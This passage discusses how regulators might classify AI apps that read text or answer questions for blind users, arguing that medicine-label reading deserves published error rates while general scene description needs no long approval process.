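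Reading printed words aloud is closer to what a magnifier does. An app that answers "How many tablets should I take?" is harder to classify, because the answer may combine the label's text with general medical knowledge. The maker's intentions also matter, so a warning against using the app to read prescriptions could support a claim that it is not a medical product, though people may still use it that way.

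Whichever category applies, regulators probably don't review the accuracy of the descriptions before release. That is reasonable for most uses, since a long approval process for an app that describes clothes and scenery would deprive blind people of a useful tool. Medicine labels are different because a misread dose could endanger a patient, and FDA says in *Step 7* that it concentrates on device software whose failure could do that. Regulators could require makers to publish error rates for blind people's own photos of medicine labels, without delaying the rest of the app.
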